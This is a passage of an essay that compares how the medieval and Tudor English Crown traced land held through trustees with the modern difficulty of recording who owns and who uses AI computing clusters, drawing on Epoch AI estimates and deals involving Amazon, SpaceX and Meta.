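Clerks who sent out follow-up writs usually recited the first jury's findings, apparently with an older inquest beside them for comparison. In the case of Anne Hastings, the escheator recalled the original twelve jurors just over a fortnight later and added two new ones. The exchequer made its own checks. Before it collected a relief from Thomas Robell, its clerks looked up what earlier holders of the manor had paid, and the payments matched the service his father's jury had described. This was a better test than most because it used records of money the Crown had received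 as well as what earlier juries had said.

The inquests on Katherine Cockerell show how well and how badly these checks could work. The incomplete returns of November 1427 included only two manors, Great Ashfield and Wangford, both in Suffolk. The documents in E-CIPM show that the Crown had found the missing land long before 1431, the date Carpenter gives for the discovery.

Within a fortnight of the Suffolk inquest, the king commissioned Sir William Phelip and William Dallyng to look for concealed wardships. By the end of January 1428 their juries had reported two manors at Little Snoring, in Norfolk. In Suffolk they had also reported four houses and 156 acres around Orford, and the right to the manor of Ickworth after the death of the widow who held it. Phelip stood to gain from each property he found, because the king granted him custody of the lands that came into royal hands through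 the granddaughter's minority.

The granddaughter died in October 1431, and new juries listed all this land again. A chancery clerk compared their answers with the returns of November 1427, noticed the gaps and sent a writ stating that the grandmother was now known to have held more. The returns to that writ, also in E-CIPM, show how little the clerk knew. Phelip had passed his custody to another knight, who had been taking the profits at Orford under the king's own grant until that October. At Little Snoring the parson had taken the profits for three years, and the jurors did not know what right he had to them.

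Carpenter is impressed that the clerks used new returns to repair old ones, and thinks it shows that they cared about the whole archive, which is probably true. But they repaired the 1427 returns with information that the Crown had already had for almost four years.

They also seem to have missed a more important problem. The earlier juries had said that Katherine held Great Ashfield of the king in chief. It was the only one of her properties they described this way, so the king's right to custody of all the others depended on it. But E-CIPM records that in October 1431 a jury said William Cryketoft was the lord of Great Ashfield. If that jury was right, the king had never been entitled to the wardship. The writs that followed asked about missing land and who the next heir was, but not about Great Ashfield.

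None of these checks could begin until somebody ordered an inquest. Henry Beaufort, the heir of the earl of Somerset, died in November 1418, but the chancery did not send out the writs until May 1425. His mother had custody of most of his lands, and Carpenter suspects the delay was meant to let her keep them.

### When records agree with each other

Carpenter suggests more generally that the chancery's clerks may have aimed for records that matched, whether or not they were true. For an earlier period, historians have found inquests on one estate that broadly agreed with each other but differed from outside sources in much of their detail.

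The fifteenth-century cases only partly support this. The clerks compared lists of land and pursued missing land. But they accepted a halving of Olney's value and apparently did not question the change of lord at Great Ashfield. Carpenter notes how much inconsistency remained. If the clerks wanted records to match, it was mainly the lists of land that they wanted to match.

Her worry is better founded where the records did match. In November 1427 the Suffolk jury valued Great Ashfield item by item: 100 acres of arable at 4d., six acres of meadow and pasture at 2s., and rents of 33s. 4d. Those items add up to

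33s. 4d. + 12s. + 33s. 4d. = 78s. 8d.

Phelip's jury, meeting less than three months later, gave the "true annual value" as 78s. 8d., exactly the total of the earlier return. Presumably someone had added up that return. In 1431 another jury, which may have made a fresh estimate, put the value at 53s. 4d. The two matching figures therefore probably come from a single estimate.

The same thing can happen in any register that gets its data from the people it registers, including Britain's register of the owners behind overseas companies. If an AI company reports its computing clusters every quarter, an official can check each report against the last one. This will catch typing errors and forgotten sites, but not a cluster that the company has left out from the start.

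Asking somebody with a different interest would help, as the king did when he sent Phelip to look for hidden land. Phelip, though, gained by finding property but not by valuing it highly, and his jury put the Orford land at £5 a year, where the juries of 1431 had put it at £10. Similarly, a chip supplier might be a good source on how many chips it had delivered but a poor one on who was using them.

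Clere's predicament also suggests that a company might declare no compute in good faith. The employee who fills in the form may never have seen the leases, especially if a subsidiary signed them. A regulator who suspected this would need to ask for the leases, because the same employee could honestly confirm the wrong answer.

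## How the Crown pursued land held by trustees

English lords were losing wardships through conveyances long before uses became common. The Statute of Marlborough of 1267, reproduced in vLex's *Stat. Marlb*, dealt with two of the methods. A father could convey his land to his eldest son while the son was a child, so that no land passed by inheritance when the father died. Or he could grant it to friends under a deed that obliged them to pay its full value or far more at the end of a fixed term. The price was meant to make the friends return the land instead, by which time the heir might be an adult. Under the statute, the lord kept his wardship in both cases.

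A lawsuit of 1371, in the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Equity*, shows how a lord could use the rule. A knight, T. de St Edmunds, claimed custody of a boy and a manor. The defendant produced a deed by which the boy's father had given the manor outright to the defendant and others. The knight replied that, under a condition not written in the deed, the group had to convey the manor to the boy when he came of age. The court let him argue this, and the defendant then had the witnesses to the deed summoned.

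The lord therefore had to prove an unwritten promise. The argument also worked best when the feoffees were only going to hand everything to the heir. If they first had to pay debts, marry off daughters and provide for younger sons, the family could say that the use had a good purpose. Some fourteenth-century inquests did find "fraud on the king's rights", but the Ames Foundation notes that juries would not normally have done so when there was a will of that kind.

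*Hannay on the Statute of Marlborough* (Ernst, 2022) summarises an article in which the legal historian Ashley Hannay questions the usual view of the Crown's efforts against uses, particularly for the reign of Henry VII (1485–1509). On that view, the Crown struggled to enforce the statute after 1410 and began a serious campaign against uses only in the 1520s.

### Charging the beneficiary's heir

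In a statute usually dated 1489, though it belongs to a session that began in January 1490, parliament confirmed the Statute of Marlborough and added a new rule for knight's-service land that feoffees held for someone "and of his heirs only". If the beneficiary died without declaring a will about the land, and the heir was under age, the lord could claim custody of both heir and land as if the beneficiary had died in possession. An adult heir had to pay relief. The feoffees kept their title in both cases.

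The exception for wills was very broad, because many landowners had created uses so that they could make wills. Suppose Sir Hugh, the invented knight with land in use worth £120 a year, held all of it by knight's service and died in 1491. If he left no will, the statute would have exposed that land to wardship for fifteen years, but a valid will of a few lines would have protected it.

A statute of 1504 had the same limit. Thomas Audley, a lawyer who later became chancellor, credited the two statutes together with ending the loss of wardships, reliefs and heriots (payments, often of the best animal, due when a tenant died). He said this in a lecture of 1526 that otherwise attacked uses at length. But he pointed out that the statute of 1489 gave a lord nothing unless the beneficiary had died without a will, and argued that a void will should count as no will. The Crown's lawyers used that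 argument nine years later.

### Henry VII's searches

Henry VII also went looking for land. Bell writes in *An Introduction to the History and Records of the Court of Wards* that chancery sent out writs wherever there was the slightest chance of a finding for the king. Many of these inquests found that the dead person had held land only from other lords. From 1491 the king appointed a long series of commissions to look for concealed lands and wardships, as an earlier king had done when he sent Phelip into Norfolk and Suffolk. Henry's officials also searched old records. He may have asked parliament for two feudal taxes in 1504 partly because collecting them would produce an up-to-date list of tenants-in-chief.

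The chancery also increased the number of people it could charge. If a tenant-in-chief left several daughters, it insisted that each take some of the land held of the king. Every daughter then became a tenant-in-chief, so prerogative wardship could apply to her other land as well.

By 1499 the royal accounts listed about seventy-five wards, and more than forty people who had taken over land without completing the formal process of getting it from the king. In 1503 Henry put Sir John Hussey in charge of wardships, who soon had an office with its own accounts. According to Bell, the lands of wards brought in £5,110 in 1504–5 and £6,434 the year after, plus more than £2,000 of arrears each year. Nobody can work out the full yield, because buyers of wardships gave bonds for the price and only the bonds' face value is known.

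The commissions were good at finding omissions, though the Crown could be slow to notice them. In June 1506 one commission inquired into Nicholas Langford, who had died twenty-eight years earlier, in April 1478. *Inquisitions Post Mortem, Henry VII, Entries 151-200* (Flower, Dawes and Wood, 1955) records that his brother Ralph had immediately taken possession of eight houses and some 300 acres in Nottinghamshire without going through the king.

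People hated these practices. After Henry died in 1509, his son had two of the ministers most associated with them, Richard Empson and Edmund Dudley, put to death. Parliament let landowners challenge untrue inquests from Henry's reign. It also required escheators to sit in open places and hear evidence in public, much as it had in 1360–1.

### A fuller kind of record

British History Online's *Inquisitions Post Mortem, Henry VII, Entries 851-870* (1955) summarises an inquest that an escheator held in Northamptonshire in June 1508 on George, earl of Kent. He was from a different family from the earl of Kent who died in 1397. The jurors found that George had once held the manor of Towcester, worth £50 a year. He had then transferred it to John Mordaunt and others "to the use of himself and his heirs" by deliberately losing a friendly lawsuit, a standard way of transferring land. When he died,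 the right to benefit from the manor passed to his son Richard, who conveyed it to Sir John Husee and others.

The Yeovil jurors of 1375 had named the new holders of the earl of Pembroke's manors and stopped there. The Northamptonshire jurors added whom the holders were acting for, who inherited that benefit and what he did with it. Nobody reading this could have taken Mordaunt for the real owner. (Husee may be the Sir John Hussey who ran the wardship office, in which case the king's own official had an interest in the manor.)

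Yet the king probably gained little from it. The manor was held from the heirs of Gilbert de Clare by fealty alone, an oath of loyalty, so the statute of 1489 did not apply. Richard also seems to have been an adult.

The inquest on John Barton, a Yorkshire landowner, is a better test because the king had more to gain. In April 1506 Barton conveyed most of his land to six feoffees to perform his will. He died ten weeks later, leaving an eighteen-year-old heir. One manor, Whenby, was worth £16 a year and held of the king by knight's service. The jurors recorded the feoffees' names and the will's contents, including 40 marks (about £27) for the marriage of each of four daughters. Despite this detailed record, the statute gave the king no claim to the manor unless he could prove collusion, because Barton had left a will.

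### Lord Dacre's will

Henry VIII tried legislation first. Hannay (2025), in *The Origins of the Statute of Uses*, thinks there were two bills before the famous lawsuit. The earlier one, probably from 1529, would have invalidated every use not enrolled in a royal court. It did not become law. The king then agreed with thirty peers that landowners could leave two-thirds of their land by will and that he would have his dues from the rest. The Commons rejected this in March 1532. The chronicler Edward Hall, a member of the Commons, remembered the king's demand as half rather than a third, but he was writing years later. Henry told the Commons that he would "search out the extremity of the law".

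The Crown got its chance when Thomas Fiennes, Lord Dacre of the South, died on 9 September 1533. Dacre had an income of over £1,000 a year and had intended about £700 of it for his eighteen-year-old grandson. Even if the king had won custody of everything, he would have collected only about £3,000 in the three years until the grandson turned 21. But a ruling against Dacre's will would also apply to everyone else's will.

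Juries in Kent and Sussex found that Dacre had made his will by fraud and collusion with his lawyers to cheat the king of the wardship. Bottomley (2023), in *Institutional Change and Property Rights before the Industrial Revolution*, infers from a memorandum by Thomas Cromwell, the king's chief minister, that the Crown had decided on this verdict before the inquest met. The trustees challenged it in Chancery, and the judges heard the arguments in 1535.

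The feoffees' lawyers argued that a dying man who provides for his children, his debts and a kinswoman's marriage is not committing fraud. They also said that the exception for wills in the statute of 1489 implied that beneficiaries could make them. One of the lawyers, Mountague, warned that changing the law now would cause confusion, since so many inheritances depended on uses. For the Crown, Richard Pollard argued that a man could not give his land away and still have it. In any case, he said, a use had to follow the same rules as the land, and the common law did not allow anyone to leave land by will.

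The feoffees seem to have had the stronger case under the law at the time, because courts had been accepting such wills for years. John Spelman, one of the judges, left an account of the private meeting at which they gave their opinions. By his account, five men thought the will void: Audley, the chancellor; Cromwell; and the judges Lyster, Baldwin and Luke. Spelman, Shelley, Fitzherbert and Fitzjames thought it valid. So did Port, but he spoke so softly that Audley and Cromwell thought he was on their side. Without the two ministers, the judges favoured the feoffees over the king by five to three.

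Accounts of the vote differ. Spelman gives no totals, but he names five on each side and treats the mistake about Port as real. Bottomley puts "mistakenly" in quotation marks and says that Audley reported a majority of six to four and that the king attended in person to make the decision unanimous. In Spelman's version, Henry summoned the judges, told them to agree, and said that those who found the will void would have his best thanks. Three judges then changed sides. Shelley was ill, and Spelman doesn't say whether Port came to the second meeting, so "unanimous" may be too strong.

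The ruling applied to past wills as well as future ones, so anyone whose title depended on an old will of land held in use could now lose the land to the dead person's heir at common law. With those titles at risk, the Commons could hardly refuse another bill.

### Moving the title

Under the Statute of Uses (1536), when one person had seisin of land for the use of another, the law treated the beneficiary as having the seisin. If a landowner conveyed a manor to three friends for his own benefit, the title passed to them and immediately back to him. Parliament also validated the wills of people who died before 1 May 1536.

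An inquest jury could still ask who was seised of the land, but the answer would now be the person who benefited from it. If Sir Hugh had died in 1537, his jurors would have had to report the land worth £120 a year that his feoffees once held, along with the land worth £40 a year that he held alone. The king's fifteen years of custody would have been worth £2,400 instead of £600, ignoring the dower of Sir Hugh's widow.

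The drafters of the new statute had overlooked sales in which the buyer had paid but the seller had not yet conveyed the land. The courts treated the seller as holding the land for the buyer's use, so under the statute the title would pass to the buyer on payment, without ceremony or document. Parliament fixed this in the same session with the Statute of Enrolments. Such a sale would transfer a freehold only if the parties put it in a sealed document and enrolled it within six months, either at Westminster or in the county.

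An abandoned draft went much further. It would have required everyone who declared a use to enrol it within forty days, or the use would be void. An officer in each shire would have recorded the uses, and interested parties could have inspected a roll in the chancery. Hannay suspects the draft was abandoned because it required too much administrative work. The draft was the closest Tudor England came to a general register of who benefited from land. The narrower statute did not last long, because lawyers switched to a form of conveyance it did not cover.

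Landowners had lost the power to leave land by will, and they wanted it back. The Statute of Wills (1540) returned most of it. Landowners who held only in socage, a tenure that owed rent or similar dues but no military service, could leave all their land by will. Those who held of the king by knight's service could leave two-thirds, and the king had his rights over the remaining third. The Commons had turned down essentially the same bargain in 1532. Under the statute, Sir Hugh could have limited the king to about £53 a year, or £800 over fifteen years.

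### What the Court of Wards collected

The same parliament set up the Court of Wards to administer wardships. Bottomley puts the court's net revenue at roughly £10,000 to £15,000 a year until 1612. Revenue was £13,316 in 1550 and £11,565 in 1610, but prices nearly doubled between those years, so its real value fell by about half. The number of estates entering wardship each year more than doubled over the same period.

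Officials and their friends took much of the difference. A note from the 1590s lists eleven payments for wardships, totalling over £3,100, but the court's records show £906 for them. The money probably went to Lord Burghley, the master of the court. Someone wrote "this note to be burned" at the bottom of the note. After 1612 revenue rose steeply, largely because the court charged more for each ward.

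Moving the title had not corrected low valuations either. In 1595 the court sold the wardship of Dorothy Dethicke, a Derbyshire heiress, for £53 6s. 8d., the inquest's figure for one year's income from her land. The buyer resold it for £866 13s. 4d. According to the next guardian's accounts, the land actually brought in £220 a year.

Now that the Crown had so much to gain from a finding of knight's service, juries could come under pressure to make one. In 1638 a Westmorland jury insisted that Henry Kitchin had held his land in socage. The court twice summoned two of the jurors to London, a round trip of at least thirty days, and eventually ordered the jury to find for the king without hearing contrary evidence. The jury did so at the third attempt. Bottomley thinks its original finding was probably correct.

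The Ames Foundation says that landowners had found new ways to avoid paying feudal incidents by the end of the sixteenth century, and that these incidents had long ceased to matter in practice when parliament formally abolished them in 1660. For example, the Statute of Uses did not affect trustees who had active duties, such as raising money for a daughter's marriage. The modern trust grew out of exceptions like this.

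Bottomley's figures make it hard to believe that avoidance was so complete. About one in nine inheritances among the peerage and gentry led to a wardship between 1513 and 1543 (663 cases among 6,060 families), and about one in four did between 1611 and 1641 (4,076 among 16,500). The family totals are rough estimates, and part of the rise came from the Crown selling monastic land with knight's service attached. The counts also don't measure how much of each estate the king got, so families may have protected much of their land while still losing custody of the heir.

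But buyers still worried about wardship. In 1635 George Flower bought a Gloucestershire manor for £2,300 under a contract that entitled him to a refund if the land was not socage. Part of it turned out not to be, and by then Flower had died, leaving a ward. The Court of Wards ordered the seller to repay £250, about 11 per cent of the price. Neither the clause nor the repayment would have been needed if wardship had been easy to avoid. Parliament abolished the court in 1646 and confirmed the abolition in 1660, when it compensated the king with a tax on goods.

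### Revenue or the state of the law

There is evidence that Henry VIII's campaign had a motive besides the obvious one of raising money. It comes from the *Damna Usuum* ("the harms of uses"), five rough pages of complaints found among Cromwell's papers. The complaints were that nobody could be sure who owned land or whom to sue, that widows lost their dower, that dishonest feoffees could leave beneficiaries without a remedy at common law, and that judges kept changing their minds. Lost feudal dues are mentioned only once, on the last page, which stops halfway down.

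The pages were probably notes for negotiating with the Commons, which would explain their emphasis. Members who had refused to give the king more money might have listened to an argument about insecure titles. Or perhaps everyone already knew about the lost revenue, so nobody needed notes on it. The complaints were not invented for these negotiations, however. Parliament had complained of "secret and unknown feoffments" in a statute of 1484, and every substantial complaint in the preamble to the Statute of Uses also appears in the *Damna Usuum*.

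The events of 1540 suggest that the king cared more about money than about uncertain titles and deathbed wills. If those had been his main concern, he would hardly have let landowners make wills again as soon as he had secured his third. The lawyers around him, especially Audley, may well have cared more about the law, and their concerns help explain why the Crown changed the rules of ownership instead of simply taxing beneficiaries, which might have raised the same money.

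### Three kinds of remedy

The Crown had tried three approaches, and a government trying to find out who controls computing clusters could try versions of each. Henry VII's commissioners and the jurors who recorded uses asked the better question of who benefited from a manor. But as in Barton's case, knowing the answer did not entitle the king to anything.

The statutes of 1489 and 1504 placed the duty on the beneficiary. This disrupted very little, because feoffees could keep their title and families could keep their settlements. But the law had to define which beneficiaries owed something, and landowners could avoid meeting that definition by making a will.

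The Statute of Uses abolished the split between title and benefit, at least for ordinary uses of freehold land. Jurors no longer needed to ask who benefited from the land, because the beneficiary now had the seisin. This was the most effective remedy for misattribution, but also the most disruptive, since it took away a power that many people had used for reasons unconnected with the king. It did not remedy omission, because somebody still had to look for any manor the jury had never heard about.

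## AI developers that run on chips other companies own

The Statute of Uses made whoever benefited from land its legal owner, but no law does this for compute. When an AI developer rents chips, the cloud company that bought them still owns them, even if it built the whole data centre for that one customer. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's largest users of compute, but they own hardly any of what they use. If a government had asked them at the end of 2025 only what compute they owned, both could have reported almost nothing.

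In 2026 Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, published estimates of who owns the world's AI chips and separate estimates of who uses them. It drew on company filings, analysts' reports, news stories and satellite images, so no one gave the figures under oath. They are still the best way to see how far the owners and users differ.

### The two lists

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) has no entry for OpenAI or Anthropic. The largest owner it lists is Google, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, so one of Google's latest chips, which can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second, counts as 2.3. According to Epoch AI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early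 2024.

Both appear near the top of the list of users in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), which gives figures for December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Who owned most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
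| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | xAI, partly with outside investors |

Epoch AI (2026) calculated the ranges by running each calculation many times with different plausible inputs and leaving out the lowest and highest 5 per cent of results.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put at 15 to 20 per cent of all the AI compute then running. The list of owners records those chips under the names of the cloud companies. The error is therefore a misattribution, because the owners' total includes the chips Anthropic uses, but a reader couldn't tell that Anthropic uses them.

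Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana is probably the clearest case of a developer running on chips another company owns. By the end of 2025 it held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium chips, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats Anthropic as the campus's only or main user. A list of owners would attribute the whole campus to Amazon.

### Counting the owners

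Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips and does not publish a list of who buys them. It does disclose roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Epoch AI used analysts' estimates to divide that half among the big companies, then compared the result with what each company said it had invested. Analysts had put Meta at about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. At that figure, the share of Meta's investment going to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, when Meta was spending heavily on AI, so Epoch AI raised Meta's figure to about 13 per cent.

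Large customers also get a discount, so their share of the chips is bigger than their share of the revenue. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, the correction is

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*).

If buyers with half the market get a 10 per cent discount, they pay 0.90 of the full price while the market average is 0.95. They therefore get about 6 per cent more chips than you would estimate from their spending (0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06). Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves are simpler to assign, because Epoch AI credits them all to the company that designed them.

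The list mostly counts chips sold, and some of those were still in warehouses or waiting for power. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. There is also no full breakdown of the smaller owners, who hold about a quarter of Nvidia's chips, and no record of which country the chips are in.

Epoch AI does not follow legal title strictly either. It says it wants to show which companies control the world's compute. If outside investors own part of a data centre through a special purpose vehicle, Epoch AI credits all the chips to the technology company behind the project. But if a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company. It is reasonable to disregard legal title in the first case and follow it in the second.

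### Counting the users

The estimate for OpenAI is based on the power capacity of its data centres, which OpenAI disclosed was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing a few months for installation. On that assumption, each megawatt corresponds to about 890 H100-equivalents.

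The main doubt is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment or also things like cooling. Epoch AI gives the second reading a 10 per cent chance, and if that reading is right, the true figure is lower. As a check, Epoch AI worked backwards from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to its estimate. The match was worse for 2024, when the check gave 506,000 and the estimate was 384,000.

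Anthropic had not published a comparable figure, so Epoch AI used OpenAI's estimate, from a memo to its investors, that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Relying on that estimate is a bit like asking Phelip about hidden land, except that Phelip gained by finding more of it, whereas a company writing to its investors might want its rival to look small. Epoch AI allowed for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

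Other evidence is only loosely consistent. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42 per cent of what OpenAI spent, but by OpenAI's figures it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. It may have paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips, or added most of its capacity late in the year. A total of over a million chips is believable given the Indiana campus and the many chips Anthropic rented elsewhere.

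These figures describe the capacity available to each developer, including idle chips. They also depend on what Epoch AI counts as a developer's compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, which may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI probably cannot move those machines to other work, and it has received no share of the revenue since April 2026. Epoch AI leaves them out. Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's models in much the same way, but Anthropic pays for that compute and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes it. Whether a chip is counted can therefore depend on how the companies keep their accounts, even when the work is nearly identical.

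Official filings sometimes omit the names of the companies they describe. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. This is almost certainly OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, earned 72 per cent of its 2025 revenue from "Customer A", which is probably Microsoft.

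### Why Google's total is not Google DeepMind's

Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind, the part of Google that develops its most advanced AI models, had about a third of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents. Counting all of them as DeepMind's would put it far ahead of OpenAI.

Only about 69 per cent of the chips were running at the end of 2025, or some 3.4 million H100-equivalents. According to Google's finance chief, about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. Much of that half served outside customers, including Anthropic, but some of it ran DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Google used the other half itself, for DeepMind's research and for consumer products, including advertising and search. Epoch AI estimated that DeepMind's work took 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the internal half, so

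3.4 million × (0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%) ≈ 1.6 million.

The two percentages are partly guesswork. DeepMind's share of the internal half could be anywhere from 40 to 81 per cent, so its range in the table is wide. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, thought that DeepMind's training alone took 40 per cent of Google's compute. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with what the finance chief said, because it would leave very little for Google's other internal uses.

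The chips that DeepMind uses are correctly listed under Google, because Google owns them and decides what they do. But Google's entry is too broad to show how much compute goes into advanced AI. It also includes the chips that Anthropic rents, which are misattributed to Google.

### SpaceX becomes a landlord

Until 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the only leading independent developer that owned most of the compute it used. SpaceX then bought xAI and, in May 2026, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, to Anthropic. Colossus 1 has over 220,000 Nvidia chips, with the computing power of about 280,000 H100s. Anthropic also got part of Colossus 2, a newer site nearby.

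No chips changed owner in this deal. A register of owners that correctly showed who was using Colossus 1 in April would have been wrong by June, and an official who updated it only after chip sales would have missed the change.

SpaceX disclosed the terms in its stock-market listing documents. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, and keeps the rights to its models and data. The payments total nearly $45 billion, the figure in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so at the full rate Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any one time. SpaceX told investors that it could take the capacity back for its own projects if it needed to.

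Ninety days is very short for a business that depends on the machines, but it is a long time for a training run. At 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed, Colossus 1 would pass 10^26 operations, the American reporting threshold of 2023, in

10^26 ÷ (280,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 900,000 seconds,

or about ten and a half days. A developer that received notice on the first day of a large run could still finish it, provided the owner did not cut it off early.

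Google also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX, probably equal to about 280,000 H100s, for $920 million a month from October 2026, even though it has the most AI chips in the world and rents some of them to Anthropic. Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and passes some on to its own customers. Anyone recording compute would need to ask the medieval jurors' question, "of whom is it held?", possibly more than once for the same cluster.

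Anthropic may soon be unable to declare that it owns no chips. Early in 2026, it was reportedly planning to buy a large number of Google-designed chips outright from Broadcom, which helps produce them. Anthropic would then own those chips, but a rule that credits every Google-designed chip to Google would still count them as Google's. Epoch AI has said it will revisit that rule. As of September, Anthropic and OpenAI still rented most of the compute they used.

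### Who owns Hyperion

Cloud companies are large, well-known businesses that own chips to rent them out. A special purpose vehicle is more like a group of feoffees, since somebody sets it up to hold one particular asset. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is the best-documented example.

Meta (2025) announced in October that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, would own 80 per cent of a joint venture to develop the campus, and Meta would own the rest. The funds put in about $7 billion in cash. Meta put in the land and the unfinished buildings, and took out about $3 billion. Meta manages the construction, will look after the property, and has agreed to lease all of it. A related company, Beignet Investor, sold $27.3 billion of bonds to pay for the project, according to Longport's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!*.

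Thomas Darell had also conveyed a manor away and taken it back on new terms, though he did not come away with $3 billion.

Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) states that the leases begin in 2029. Each lasts four years, and Meta can renew it for a total of up to twenty. If Meta leaves early, it may have to compensate the venture for a fall in the campus's value. It has guaranteed a minimum value for each property, totaling about $28 billion at first and declining over time. For example, if Meta gave up a building with a guaranteed value of $3 billion when it was worth $2 billion, it would owe the venture $1 billion, if the other conditions were met. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that this guarantee had set off a bidding war among lenders.

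Meta therefore bears much of the risk that the campus will lose value, although the venture owns it. Meta's balance sheet for March 2026 values its stake in the venture at $2.37 billion, but a note to the accounts puts its maximum possible loss at $45.99 billion, which also includes the rent, the guarantee and its remaining share of the building costs.

### The accountants' test

Accountants have long had a version of the Crown's problem, because a company can keep debts out of its accounts by putting them in an entity that somebody else formally owns. American rules call this a variable interest entity if, roughly speaking, its shareholders have put in too little money to carry its risks or lack the usual power to run it. Another company must then include the entity's assets and debts in its own accounts if both of these are true:

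- it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance;
- it must absorb losses, or can receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

The rules call that company the primary beneficiary. It does not need to own a majority of the shares, or any of them.

Sir Hugh, the invented knight, would have met both conditions, because he ran the manors that his feoffees held and took the income. An accountant would therefore have put the manors on his balance sheet.

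Meta concluded that it was not Hyperion's primary beneficiary. It said that the venture's performance would depend most on decisions about finding new tenants or selling the buildings, and that it did not have the power to make them. By that reasoning Meta did not meet the first condition, so the second did not matter, and Meta did not argue that it had little to lose.

This is arguable. If Meta leaves after four years, the venture will own an enormous data centre designed for a single tenant, and its investors' returns will depend heavily on what the venture does next. If Meta stays for twenty years, the venture will hardly face those decisions, and Meta's choices about renewing the leases will have mattered more. The answer therefore depends largely on how likely Meta is to leave, and its guarantee gives it a reason to stay. Longport reported that Ernst & Young, Meta's auditor, had warned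 about the accounting. According to IFR's *Hyperion irony*, investors should read the warning as a sign that the decision was borderline, which is different from the auditor refusing to approve the accounts.

Even if Meta is right, the answer is of limited use to anyone asking who controls compute. The test is about who can affect the venture's profits, and the venture is a property business. From 2029 Meta will presumably decide what runs at Hyperion every day, even if it has no say over who rents the buildings after it leaves.

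The venture may not own the chips. Meta announced that the $27 billion covers buildings, power, cooling and connectivity, but did not mention chips. If Meta buys them itself, a list of chip owners will be correct, and the misattribution will appear only in lists of data centres. Epoch AI, however, expects Hyperion's compute to be jointly owned. Either way, the arrangement is likely to spread. In March 2026 Meta approved a plan to hand over another $1.48 billion of data-centre assets, mostly land and unfinished buildings, for joint development with a third party.

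### The Colossus chips

SpaceX accounts for a similar-looking deal quite differently. SpaceWar reported that Valor, an investment firm run by SpaceX board member Antonio Gracias, leases chips to SpaceX's AI business for payments of about $20.2 billion. On paper, SpaceX's side had sold the chips to Valor and rented them back.

SpaceX's auditor, PwC, did not accept that the chip deal with Valor was really a sale, according to JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall*. The company on SpaceX's side had kept operational control of the chips, and Valor was in effect a lender with the chips as security. SpaceX therefore had to record about $9 billion as debt, and it has also guaranteed the payments. Its balance sheet for the end of 2025 shows only about $4.5 billion of debt and leases owed to related parties, so the larger figure probably includes agreements that took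 effect later.

PwC had to decide whether the seller had given up control of the chips, not who was the primary beneficiary of an entity. The seller had kept control, so the result was rather like that of the Statute of Uses, though only for accounting purposes. Valor can still be the legal owner, but SpaceX's accounts show the debt under the name of the company that runs the chips.

If Anthropic rents any of these chips, three companies could be named as the holder of the same machine. Valor would have the title, SpaceX would list the machine in its accounts, and Anthropic would decide what to run on it.

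### How far a cloud provider resembles a feoffee

Both arrangements separate title from use. Beyond that the two are not very alike.

A feoffee usually did not interfere with the manor while the former owner was alive. A cloud provider keeps the machines running, replaces broken ones, chooses its customers and sets their terms, and uses other machines in the same fleet for its own work. It also charges its customers, whereas feoffees did not normally collect rent from the person they held the land for.

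Landowners also chose feoffees they trusted to hold their land, whereas Anthropic rents compute from Google and SpaceX, which both develop models that compete with its own. A beneficiary could take a dishonest feoffee to the chancellor, but SpaceX can take back Colossus 1 just by giving 90 days' notice.

An ordinary medieval lease is a closer match. A landowner who let a manor for ten years kept the seisin, and a jury was right to list the manor as his, since he received the rent and would get the land back when the lease ended. Similarly, Amazon really does own the chips in Indiana. It paid for them, earns money from them, and will keep them if Anthropic leaves.

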